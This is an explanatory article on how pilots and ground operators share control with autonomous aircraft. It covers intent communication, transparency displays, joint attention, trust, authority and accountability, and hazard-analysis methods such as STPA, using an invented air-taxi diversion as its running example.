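# Safety when pilots and operators work with autonomous aircraft: intent, attention, emotion, trust and accountability

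## Who works with autonomous aircraft, and how

Human–autonomy teaming in aviation is the sharing of flight tasks between people and machines that can choose some of their own actions. The person may be in the cockpit, in the cabin, at a ground control station or in another aircraft. Autopilots have long held headings and altitudes that a pilot sets. Designers now want aircraft computers to select routes or landing sites themselves, and people who fly with these computers need to know more about them than how to turn them on.

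### Automation, autonomy and teams

Automation carries out set functions, while autonomy also chooses among actions without anyone telling it which to take. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare the autopilot to a lift, because the pilot sets an altitude much as a passenger presses the button for a floor, and can easily check the result. They argue that the same pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman, although the pilot's safety depends on a machine in both cases. This is a thought experiment rather than a measurement, but it illustrates the difference well. The pilot can verify what the autopilot does, but can only trust that the drone will act sensibly in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

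The distinction between automation and autonomy is less sharp than the two definitions suggest. Both kinds of machine run algorithms, so Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They classify a system as automation if it takes over a task when body sensors show that the pilot's workload is high. Such a system may look attentive, but a designer fixed both the threshold and the response. One aircraft can also contain both automation and autonomy. The loop that keeps it level is automation, while the function that selects an emergency landing site may be autonomy.

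*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a human–machine team as people and machine agents who work interdependently toward a collective goal. It adds that the machine needs some independence of action. A warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people has that independence, but it doesn't form a team with them unless their tasks depend on each other. In an aircraft, a pilot choosing where to land needs the computer's estimate of the remaining energy, and the computer can account for a passenger's illness only if the pilot enters it. Neogi and colleagues think that a real teammate would need more autonomy than current systems have, and researchers dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for a machine at all. A more modest working definition of a human–autonomy team is at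 least one person and one machine agent whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal.

One reason to keep a person involved is that pilots handle many problems passengers never hear about. *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility* (Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs, 2024) cites a finding that pilots step in to manage aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 percent of those incidents, and no checklist or procedure covered the problem in over 45 percent of the malfunction cases. Someone or something has to handle such problems, but these figures come from today's aircraft and don't show how many a capable machine could have handled.

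### Four working arrangements

A single pilot working with an automated co-pilot is the arrangement closest to present practice. Much of the interest in it is financial. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, relays the argument that airlines would spend less on pilots and have less trouble finding and training enough of them. ALPA, the airline pilots' union, which opposes a move to one pilot, points out that US rules still require at least two in large passenger and cargo aircraft. The arrangement is more likely to start in smaller aircraft, especially air taxis, which are electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city.

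Air taxis are not yet in passenger service in the United States. Two American makers, Joby and Archer, have moved their first passenger flights to 2027, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026). In November 2026, Archer flew its Midnight aircraft in the Los Angeles area with a pilot but no paying passengers, using an ordinary runway. The aircraft had no type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a design, and had not yet changed from vertical take-off to flight on the wing in piloted flight, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Flugtaxi über Los Angeles* (2026).

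The lone pilot of an air taxi can look out of the window, hear a change in a motor's sound, talk to passengers and controllers, and choose another destination, but may not have direct control of the machinery. All the designs that Neogi and colleagues surveyed use an indirect flight control system, in which the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that drives the rotors and control surfaces. They write that if the computer that balances an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do.

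An operator who supervises several drones from the ground is further removed from the flying than a pilot on board. Engineers call this an m:N operation, in which m operators together supervise N aircraft. The operator can redirect an aircraft, land it, pass it to a colleague or, because nobody is aboard, ditch it on land. But radio links have delays and gaps, so designers leave fast corrections to the aircraft. Kaliardos and colleagues give the example of an operator who cannot set a bank angle and can only issue commands to the autopilot. The operator also cannot hear a failing engine or feel turbulence, and has to monitor the radio link, which terrain or an abrupt manoeuvre can cut.

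The work gets harder when one operator is responsible for several aircraft. In another of their examples, one of an operator's five aircraft loses propulsion, and the operator hands the other four to a colleague to deal with it. That works unless a second problem occurs at the same time. Then someone has to decide which aircraft waits and who takes over which, and people who switch between tasks become slower and make more errors. According to Neogi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already allowing such operations with small drones by 2025, but through waivers that it reviewed case by case.

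A fighter pilot can direct uncrewed wingmen while flying their own aircraft. An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft without a pilot that carries out orders from a crewed aircraft. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and uncrewed wingmen were in flight trials in 2026. The pilot can assign a wingman a task and change it while the communication link holds, but cannot also fly the wingman by hand. So the pilot has the worries that Lyons and colleagues list, which resemble worries about a human teammate: whether the wingman will help when needed, whether it and the pilot understand the threats in the same way, and whether they can communicate enough to keep up with a changing fight.

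Mission crew aboard an autonomous aircraft do a job other than flying, such as operating a camera or treating a patient. They have the least control over the flight path, although they have the most direct stake in it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, a 2024 study, cites a prediction that autonomous agents could replace the pilot, the navigator or the photographer in a surveillance crew. If a machine replaces the pilot, there may be nobody aboard who can land the aircraft. The photographer can ask for another pass, report something that the aircraft's sensors missed and, if the designers allow it, call off the flight.

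### How two pilots share a flight today

At any moment in an airline flight, one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The FAA set out these roles in a November 2015 safety alert, *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and energy, and stays engaged in that task even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring keeps track of the controllers' instructions and the state of the aircraft, calls out any deviation and intervenes if necessary. If the pilot flying has to attend to something else, they hand over control first. One pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it, and the handover includes a short briefing on the state of the aircraft.

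The second role used to be called "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), a circular that has since lapsed, said this name "misses the point" because research on crews, accident data and pilots' own experience had all shown how much depends on the second pilot's monitoring.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes how the monitoring pilot's challenge can escalate from a callout to taking control. On an approach to land, the monitoring pilot might call "1-dot high", meaning that the instrument shows the aircraft one mark above its proper descent path. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to the path. If two calls in a row get no response, the airline's procedure can direct the monitoring pilot to announce a takeover, break off the landing and become the pilot flying.

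Crews learned to work like this after a series of accidents in which people failed more often than machinery. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe two from the 1970s in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. A United Airlines crew ran out of fuel, and an Eastern Air Lines crew crashed while distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. A 1979 NASA simulator study then suggested that a crew's performance was related to how the captain led and communicated. The accidents and the study led to crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information, cross-check and divide work. The early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed personalities, and pilots did not much like them. Later training focused on behaviour that an instructor can observe in a simulator.

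One such behaviour is to state an intention before acting on it. Shively and colleagues describe the drill as "Verbalize Verify Monitor". One pilot says "I intend to turn right", the other checks that a right turn fits the plan, and both watch that the aircraft does turn right. The check gives the second pilot a chance to object before the aircraft turns.

Crews also learn to watch each other's workload and to move tasks when one of them has too many. In an emergency, the captain may give the first officer both the flying and the radio, which the monitoring pilot normally handles, so that the captain can run a checklist and plan a new destination. The captain stays in command no matter who is flying.

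Such arrangements are easily disrupted. The FAA's 2017 circular describes an airline that required a passenger announcement whenever a flight passed 10,000 feet. The announcement distracted one pilot just when the crew was likely to receive new altitude clearances and radio frequencies, and the airline dropped the rule. All this guidance describes what crews should do, but a review of airline manuals found the two roles poorly defined in some of them, which led the FAA to issue its 2015 alert.

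### An air taxi decides to divert

Without a second pilot, one of the two people needed for most of these procedures is missing. An invented example shows the resulting gaps. An air taxi with one pilot and two passengers is approaching a rooftop landing pad in a city. The controller reports that another aircraft is blocking the pad and a helicopter is passing on the left, and asks the pilot to hold. While the pilot is answering, the flight computer calculates that hovering would drain the battery below its reserve, so it selects a second pad to the east and begins to turn.

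In a two-pilot crew, the monitoring pilot would be on the radio, and the pilot flying would have announced the diversion before starting the turn. In the air taxi, the only person aboard who could check the plan is busy talking.

Intent communication means letting the other party know one's goal, next action and reasons in time to act on them. A pilot who sees only a turn cannot tell whether the autonomous aircraft is diverting, avoiding a helicopter or malfunctioning. A related term, transparency, refers to how much a machine shows of what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The pilot may miss a spoken message if the controller is talking at the same time, or a text message while looking outside.

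The pilot is looking left for the helicopter while the computer is responding to the battery. Both hazards are real, but the pilot and the computer do not have joint attention, which requires two parties to attend to the same thing and each to know that the other is doing so. Shively and colleagues point out that people and automation start with different information. The computer receives more detailed sensor data than a person could take in, but the person understands other people far better.

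Operator state is a person's momentary capacity to do the task, as affected by workload, fatigue, stress or startle. A human colleague would hear the strain in an overloaded pilot's voice and take over the radio, but a computer needs some way of measuring the pilot's state. Shively and colleagues also point out that if the computer takes over a task, it has to inform the pilot, and the alert may distract someone who is already too busy. They suggest that the pilot could start the transfer instead, by voice or with a button, though that relies on an overloaded person to ask for help.

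The pilot must also decide whether to accept the diversion. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine or accepting its advice. A pilot with ten seconds to spare may rely on a plan without trusting it, because there is no time to make another. Safety requires trust calibration, a match between the person's trust and what the machine can do in the situation at hand. The computer's battery estimate may deserve full trust while its choice of pad does not, for instance if a passenger has chest pains and the pilot knows that the eastern pad is far from any hospital.

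Authority is the power to carry out or command an action. Responsibility is the duty to see that the action's outcome is acceptable. Accountability is being the one who must explain the outcome and bear its consequences. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, treat responsibility and accountability as one, but different parties can hold them. If a diversion ends in an accident, for example, a manufacturer may have to account for an outcome that the pilot had the duty to prevent. Shively and colleagues expect the human pilot to remain in command, and so ultimately responsible, for the foreseeable future. The law also starts by holding the pilot in command responsible.

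The air taxi's computer therefore had the authority to begin a turn for which the pilot was responsible. Ijtsma and colleagues call this a mismatch and show that the responsible party has to gather information about the other's action, monitor it and perhaps intervene. The air-taxi pilot had to check the battery estimate, the new pad and the traffic on the way there before the radio call was over.

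## What theories of teamwork require of a machine

Researchers described the air-taxi pilot's difficulties in general terms years before electric air taxis existed. Their theories draw on how people coordinate and on cases where earlier automation confused crews. A designer can use these theories to work out how and why a pairing of pilot and computer could fail, but not how often it will.

### Four requirements of joint activity

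*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. They must agree to work together, be predictable to each other, be open to each other's direction, and maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues derive ten challenges for software from these requirements.

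They call the agreement to work together, which is usually tacit, a Basic Compact. It commits each party to put shared goals ahead of their own short-term ones, correct misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights so that other drivers know not to expect normal driving.

Aircraft software meets the last of these commitments only if it warns the pilot before it reaches the limit of what it can handle. The automation that Klein and colleagues describe gave no such warning. When ice makes the lift on the two wings uneven, an autopilot can correct for the difference and hold the aircraft level, so the crew sees nothing unusual until the autopilot is near its limit. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch as they do. Klein and colleagues write that this general problem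 had featured in several aviation incidents and accidents. They do not count the flights on which an autopilot corrected for ice and the aircraft landed safely, so readers cannot work out how often such corrections lead to an incident or accident.

An alarm at a fixed limit, the usual remedy, tends to come too early or too late because it ignores the circumstances, according to Klein and colleagues. In the air taxi, an alarm at 30 percent battery would be a nuisance on a calm day with a free pad directly below, but it could come too late in a headwind with the nearest free pad across the city. Amy Pritchett, the head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said in a 2026 conference talk that most autonomous systems still cannot recognise their own limits and call for help (reported in Aerospace America, 2026).

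Pilots can plan their own actions only if they can predict the software's, and the software must also predict what the pilots will do. People who work together for years learn each other's habits, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures. Airline callouts also make pilots predictable to each other, because two pilots who have never flown together both know what "1-dot high" requires of them.

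Software that adapts to its user may be harder to predict. Klein and colleagues expect that the more a system adjusts to an operator's style, the more reluctant the operator will be to adjust to the system. An air-taxi computer that learned from a pilot's past choices when to ask before diverting might suit the pilot on most days but still surprise them when a landing pad is blocked. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning in flight, and treats the safety of the second kind as a research topic.

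Directability is the capacity to change what another party is doing as conditions and priorities change. An off switch provides very little of it. If the air-taxi pilot rejects the eastern pad by switching off the route planner, the pilot has to find another pad alone while talking to the controller. Klein and colleagues suggest policies, which are limits that a person can set and change without anyone rewriting the software. Before take-off, the pilot could set a policy that lets the computer slow down or hold by itself but requires it to get the pilot's approval before changing the destination, unless the battery is too low to wait.

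Sometimes the pilot needs to change the goal as well. Traditional planning software takes a set of goals and produces a complete plan. Klein and colleagues consider this unsuitable for work in which people revise their goals as they go. If a passenger develops chest pains, landing near a hospital becomes more important than landing with plenty of battery left. Software that cannot represent this change will keep proposing the wrong landing pad, even if its battery estimate is accurate.

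Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and it erodes unless they check it. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to make sure. An aircraft computer skips this check if it displays a warning and then treats the pilot as informed.

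The parties also have to limit the time and attention all this coordination takes. A computer that announced every small correction would make the diversion hard to notice among routine messages.

Designers of working systems rarely used such research, according to the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). The guide turns the research into general requirements, which engineers adapt to a particular system by interviewing the people who do the job. For a system used by a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager, it recommends at least nine interviews, three for each role. Interviews can reveal needs that a general theory leaves out, but nine people are too few to show how common a need is.

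### What the computer shows the pilot

Much of what teamwork requires of a machine is covered by two properties that Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue for in *How to make automated systems team players*: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they need to. The second depends on the first, because a pilot who cannot see the aircraft's plan has no reason to change it until the aircraft turns.

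*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes what the pilot would need to see. Its model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The model has three levels of information about the machine. The table applies them to the air taxi's diversion, with invented messages.

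| Level | What the machine shows | Message to the air-taxi pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | "Diverting to the east pad. Turning now." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Holding here would take the battery below reserve. The east pad is the nearest free one." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | "Landing in four minutes with the reserve intact. Wind at the pad uncertain." |

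From the level 1 message, the pilot knows that the turn is a diversion and not a malfunction or an attempt to avoid the helicopter, but cannot judge whether the diversion is wise. From the level 2 reasons, the pilot learns that the computer considered the battery and the free pads but not the distance to a hospital. The level 3 forecast helps the pilot decide whether there is time to look for a better option.

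In Endsley's account, each stage builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't require a display to work this way, and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. "East pad, four minutes, reserve intact" is short enough to take in between two radio calls. But it omits the reasons, which were the pilot's only clue that the computer had not accounted for a hospital. A designer who shortens the message has to decide in advance which errors the pilot will be able to catch.

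Greater transparency need not increase trust, and Chen and colleagues don't expect it to. For trust to be calibrated, a pilot who learns that the battery estimate is unreliable should trust it less. Chen and colleagues do expect extra information to add work for the person reading it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) recounts that experiments have since given mixed results on whether it does.

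The 2018 paper also extends the model so that information flows both ways. In one example, a simulated robot that carries a squad's supplies displays its reading of what the soldiers are doing. An air taxi could similarly display that it has registered the pilot as busy on the radio. The pilot would then know why the computer had shortened or delayed a message, and could correct the computer if the call was already over.

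### Conditions for joint attention

The brigade commander made his call to secure joint attention. Developmental psychologists also use this term, but they disagree about its definition. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows* (2025), some apply it whenever one person looks where another is looking, while others require that the two people know together that they are attending to the same thing. Siposova and Carpenter, in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, find little agreement after more than 40 years of work and think the term covers several different skills.

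Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, separates three of these skills. When a loud noise makes a group of monkeys look the same way, they share only a direction of gaze. An animal that looks where another is looking, even behind a barrier, is following the other's gaze. Joint attention in his strict sense requires each party to know that the other knows that they are attending to the same thing.

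In an experiment by Wolf and Tomasello, chimpanzees and bonobos that had watched a video with a partner stayed closer to that partner afterwards than if the two had watched different videos. Children stayed closer to a human partner who had turned to look at them just as the video began than to one who hadn't, but the look made no difference to the chimpanzees. Tomasello concludes that great apes know when they and a partner are looking at the same thing, but don't coordinate their attention the way children do.

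A computer can easily meet the condition of attending to the same object. The air taxi's sensors could track the helicopter on the left as well as the pilot could. But computers can track many things at once, so it makes more sense to say that a computer is attending to whatever its current decision depends on, which during the diversion was the battery.

Overlapping attention can also be worthless. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) discusses software agents rewarded in training for attending to the same part of a scene. Two agents trained together could learn to earn the reward by attending to an arbitrary spot unrelated to the task, which would not help either agent work with a new partner.

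Only the machine can detect its partner's gaze. Cameras can estimate where a pilot is looking, and *Eyes ahead* reviews technologies that allow humanoid robots to follow a person's gaze. A flight computer has no eyes to show the pilot what it is focusing on. Adding a robot's face would not necessarily help. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) cites findings that a robot's gaze doesn't reliably direct people's attention as a human's does, and that people look at a robot for longer than at a human partner in a similar task. A pilot searching for a helicopter cannot spare that time. A plain outline on the display around whatever the computer is responding to would work better.

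The hardest condition is that both parties know they share attention. Earlier studies credited a child or an ape with joint attention if it looked back and forth between an object and an adult. Tomasello considers this very weak evidence, since the child may only be checking that the adult is still there. Similarly, a pilot whose eyes a camera records moving between the battery display and the window may not be knowingly sharing attention with the aircraft.

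Communication can reduce that doubt. *Analysis of the cognitive processes* describes the view of the psychologists Carpenter and Liebal that strangers in a cinema attend to the film in parallel, and attend jointly only once they exchange a smile or a remark about it. But according to the paper, even successful messages don't always make a fact fully open to both sides. Two commanders planning a joint attack, for instance, can confirm each other's messages indefinitely without being certain that the last one arrived. Flight crews stop after one or two confirmations, which leaves a little doubt but lets them get on with flying.

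A computer could apply a similar practical test. In *CoMind* (2026), the instructions for labelling joint attention in videos of shared tasks require both participants to look at the same object, typically for at least half a second, and to show some awareness that they share it, for example by mentioning it, gesturing or handing it over. An aircraft computer could record that it displayed the battery warning, that the pilot looked at it, and that the pilot answered "battery, checked". If the computer also displayed this record, the pilot could correct any errors.

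For safety, the computer must respond differently when the pilot has not noticed something, as the commander did when he made his call. This matters more than whether keeping such a record counts as knowledge, which philosophers may doubt. The record can also be wrong, because people sometimes look at a warning without taking it in. If the computer stopped repeating the warning after such a glance, it would be more dangerous than one with no camera.

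### Teammate or tool

It may seem natural to call a computer a teammate if it can meet some of these conditions. Lyons and colleagues argue that people who depend on a machine as closely as on a wingman draw on habits of cooperation that humans evolved while foraging and fighting in groups. In their view, people ordinarily treat a machine as a tool, but under the right conditions it can become a teammate, and person and machine then act together more fluently. They want designers to learn which tasks benefit from social cues and how to use those cues.

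The FAA gives the opposite advice. Its roadmap includes the principle "Avoid Personification", which means treating AI as an algorithm or a computer, not a human. Under this principle, an AI system can perform autopilot functions and affect the crew's duties, but it cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management. In the roadmap, the FAA even avoids mentioning trust in AI.

One of the FAA's reasons is that people who speak of the software as a colleague may come to think it can be held responsible for a mistake, when that responsibility belongs to its designer or the pilot. The other is that pilots need to understand how a system works and fails, and software that does a person's job doesn't fail as a person does. A tired co-pilot slows down and makes slips that a captain will recognise, whereas a faulty battery estimate may look as reliable as a correct one.

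*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) takes the criticism further and calls the comparison between people and machines a false equivalence. Engineers who copy human teamwork tend to keep surface features, such as a voice or eye contact, and lose the abilities behind them, so users expect too much of the machine. The paper also argues that an imbalance in what teammates have at stake is generally enough to undermine trust. A human wingman shares the danger of the mission, but an uncrewed one has no stake in its own survival. Pilots do rely on autopilots, which have nothing at stake either, but an autopilot's work is far easier to check.

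The same paper concedes that people respond socially even to simple computers, and that bans on words rarely succeed. Keeping "copilot" out of FAA documents may not change how pilots react to a computer's voice in the headset. The paper also describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, in which people worked with a human or machine partner, either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. People sent more messages about the task when they treated the partner as a teammate, and sent as many to the machine as to the human. But they acknowledged messages only when the partner was human. Crews confirm shared attention by acknowledging each other, so an airline that wanted pilots to acknowledge a computer would probably have to require it in a procedure, whatever it called the computer.

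Klein and colleagues are closer to the FAA's position than their title suggests. They warn that people often guess what a teammate is thinking by imagining what they would think themselves, and that this usually fails with machines. In 2004 they saw no prospect of automation that could fully enter into a Basic Compact, but they thought a machine might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice can, taking words literally and anticipating poorly.

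Klein and colleagues want software that can negotiate goals, while the FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with a system as they would with a person. These positions are compatible if the exchange is explicit. A pilot who selects "hospital required" and receives a new list of pads has changed the computer's goal without treating it as a colleague. The FAA's concern applies if the pilot remarks that a passenger looks grey and assumes that the computer will start looking for a hospital, as a human co-pilot would. None of these arguments shows how often the word "teammate" would lead pilots to make that mistake.

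Pritchett's 2026 talk combines parts of both positions. She wants engineers to design human–autonomy teams, and says interdependent systems are harder to design than independent ones. But she holds that the human can delegate authority to the machine, and revoke it, without delegating responsibility for a safe outcome. US rules leave that responsibility with the pilot in command, even if that pilot is on the ground.

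She objects to designs in which the machine works alone while a person waits to catch its failures. She cites a 1951 National Research Council report to point out that people are poor monitors. A pilot who rarely flies by hand is also badly prepared to take over. She would give routine radio calls to the automation and leave more of the flying to the pilot. In the air taxi, that could have freed the pilot to check the diversion.

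Aerospace America reports that Pritchett also wants autonomous systems to explain their strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp quickly. Her example is a pilot who tells a colleague that they will slow down if they meet turbulence. When the controller first asked the pilot to hold, the air taxi's computer could similarly have announced that it would propose the east pad if the wait exceeded two minutes. The pilot could then have objected before the battery forced a decision.

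## Hazard analyses and computer models of shared control

Engineers can look for dangerous ways of dividing work between the pilot and the computer before the aircraft is built, while the design is still easy to change. They list what each may command, then work out what happens if the commands conflict, come late or never come. But they can only examine situations included in the model, and the modeled pilot is always simpler than a real one.

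### How a mismatch creates work

The air taxi's diversion was an authority–responsibility mismatch because the computer could begin a turn for which the pilot was responsible. The pilot therefore had to check the turn. A designer who gives the computer a task also gives the pilot new work, which is easy to overlook because lists of who steers, navigates or talks on the radio leave it out.

Some electric aircraft are hard to control as they slow down and shift from wing lift to rotor lift. Neogi and colleagues describe a proposal to automate this phase with a hover mode, which could switch on by itself below a certain speed, control how quickly the aircraft slows down, or bring it to a stop at a chosen point. The pilot remains responsible for the landing in each version but must check different things. For example, the pilot must notice that the mode has switched on in the first version and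 judge whether the aircraft will stop in the right place in the last.

Pritchett said at a workshop that the National Academies summarised that current designs inherently create such mismatches. In remarks published by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, she also said people's tasks are becoming rarer and more difficult.

It is unclear how well people can do this monitoring. Pritchett relies on a 1951 report, but Neogi and colleagues point out that the report calls people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. If that is right, some monitoring failures come from badly designed tasks and displays, which engineers can change. A pilot who has to confirm the battery reserve before each flight leg is more likely to notice a problem than one who watches a green light for hours.

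Designers can estimate this extra monitoring work in advance by simulating all the activities in an operation together, as *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) describes. They can then compare many ways of dividing the tasks before choosing one.

### A simulated day of drone deliveries

Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated an imagined service that delivers cookies by small drone, with remote operators who cannot see the aircraft. According to Neogi and colleagues, five electric vehicles flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, in a simulated day. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

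The model consisted of actions, each with its own timing and information needs, and agents with limited capacity for work. During the simulation, the software checked whether the agent authorised to perform each action was also responsible for the outcome. If not, it could generate a monitoring action. The researchers tried basic, full and extended monitoring, and measured each agent's workload, the information each agent needed and how long the whole operation took.

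None of the forms of monitoring detected the bad battery every time without ever raising a false alarm, and accuracy varied greatly with when the monitoring took place and how information was spread across the team. Neogi and colleagues explain that the monitoring agent and the acting agent have different knowledge and information, and look at the situation at different times. For example, a technician who inspects a drone in the morning may know the battery's history but not the afternoon's headwind, while an operator who authorises the afternoon flight may know about the wind but see only a charge reading that looks normal.

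The results also depended on what counted as a correct detection. One operational criterion was whether the vehicle had too little battery to finish its mission. Another compared what happened with an idealised model of the process. A battery that drains faster than it should may still have enough charge for a short delivery, so an alarm could be correct by the second criterion but false by the first.

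More monitoring added to the agents' workload and to the information they had to exchange. Busy agents put monitoring off until it was too late to help. Putting it off is tempting because a missed check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong, whereas a late delivery has immediate consequences. Airline crews counter this temptation with procedures that explicitly require monitoring, and Neogi and colleagues think new operations might need similar ones.

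The researchers had to assume what each agent could do and how much work it could handle. They can use their simulation to compare ways of dividing the tasks under those assumptions. Finding out how often a tired operator would miss a failing battery requires studies of people.

### Finding unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps engineers work out which faults to look for, whereas the Penn State researchers already knew theirs. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the method from the idea that safety depends on control as well as on reliable parts. An aircraft can crash even if every component works as designed, because a command can be wrong for the situation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes that the method can help engineers anticipate.

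In the first of its four steps, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In this method, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Neogi and colleagues give the example of a device with an exposed high-voltage part. The designer can remove the hazard, which is the exposure, but can't control where people put their hands. Neogi and colleagues criticise a common aviation definition of a hazard as, roughly, any condition that might affect safety, because it would include improving weather.

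In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what feedback each controller receives. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the state of what it controls. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which software proposes a course of action for a fleet of drones and a human operator approves it.

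The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a necessary command, give one that is dangerous in the circumstances, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. In the drone example, the operator approves the plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission.

The fourth step is to work out why that could happen. Here, the software might revise its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. Neither the software nor the operator has failed, and a faster computer could make the problem worse. The designers can turn this scenario into a requirement, such as that the software must not change a plan during a review unless the plan has become dangerous. STPA produces such scenarios and requirements, but not estimates of how often each scenario would occur.

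### Extending the method to teams

A command that is safe by itself may be dangerous because of what a partner does at the same time. Kopeikin and colleagues considered existing hazard analysis methods inadequate for such cases, so they began by describing how controllers can work together.

They classify the structure of an interaction in seven ways. The first is whether the controllers are people, machines or both, and the second is whether one supervises the other. The third, behavioural intent, is whether they cooperate, compete or have mixed motives. The fourth, connectivity, is which controllers are linked. The fifth is whether they exchange information actively, such as by sending messages, or passively, with one only observing the other. The sixth is whether roles are fixed in advance, change during the operation or arise as needed. The seventh is whether the same designers developed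 the controllers together or the controllers first interact in the field.

The structure influences nine "dynamics", or patterns of collaborative control. The table explains them with invented examples.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers' pictures of the situation agree | Pilot and computer both know that the pad is blocked |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with each other | Two aircraft agree which will pass first |
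| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help each other complete a task | The pilot reports an obstacle that the computer then steers around |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may act on the same process | Pilot and computer can both command a climb |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a power to another | The computer returns steering to the pilot |
| Dynamic authority | The division of powers changes during the operation | The computer may choose the route only in cruise |
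| Dynamic hierarchy | Supervisory relationships change | A wingman takes orders from a different pilot |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | A second operator joins in an emergency |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A hill cuts the radio link |

Kopeikin and colleagues used this framework to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. The systems ranged from flight formations and collision-avoidance equipment already in use to swarms and ground support for single pilots. The researchers found each of the nine dynamics in the design of some systems. Machine systems not yet in service tended to show more of the dynamics than those already flying, so designers were planning kinds of shared control for which there was little service experience. They caution that their sample doesn't represent all aerospace systems, so it cannot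 show how common each dynamic is.

### Aborting a landing with two controllers

Analysts use the extended method, STPA-Teaming, to look for dangerous combinations of commands. For example, during the air taxi's approach to a rooftop pad, the pilot and the computer can both give the command "abort the landing", which tells the aircraft to stop descending and climb away. The situations and hazards in the table are invented, but the combinations follow the pattern that Kopeikin and colleagues set out.

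| Who commands the abort | Situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A maintenance cart is standing on the pad | The aircraft descends onto an occupied pad |
| Only the pilot | The computer hasn't detected the cart and keeps steering for the pad | Opposing commands hold the aircraft low over the cart |
| Only the computer | The computer mistakes a shadow for a cart while the battery is near its reserve | The aircraft leaves a usable pad without enough energy to reach another |
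| Both | The pilot turns left while climbing, and the computer turns right | The turns cancel out and the aircraft flies toward a building ahead |
| The computer, then the pilot after a late handover | The computer stops commanding the climb before the pilot starts | The aircraft sinks back toward the pad |

None of these combinations is always dangerous. For example, if the cart is real, the battery is full and the computer has control, the designers want the computer to abort on its own. Analysts therefore have to specify a situation for each combination before they can identify a hazard.

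They then look for causes. For example, both controllers might fail to abort because the pilot expects the sensors to detect a cart, while the designers left the pilot to judge the state of the pad. Inspecting the sensors alone would not reveal this gap in authority or responsibility. The designers could close it by deciding who must check the pad and displaying whether the check has been done.

If only the pilot aborts, this could be because the software treats stick input as a request to adjust the approach rather than abandon it. A separate abort button that always cancels the descent would remove this ambiguity. It would also make it more important to solve the false alarm in the third row, because designers have to decide whether the pilot can also cancel an abort that the computer has begun.

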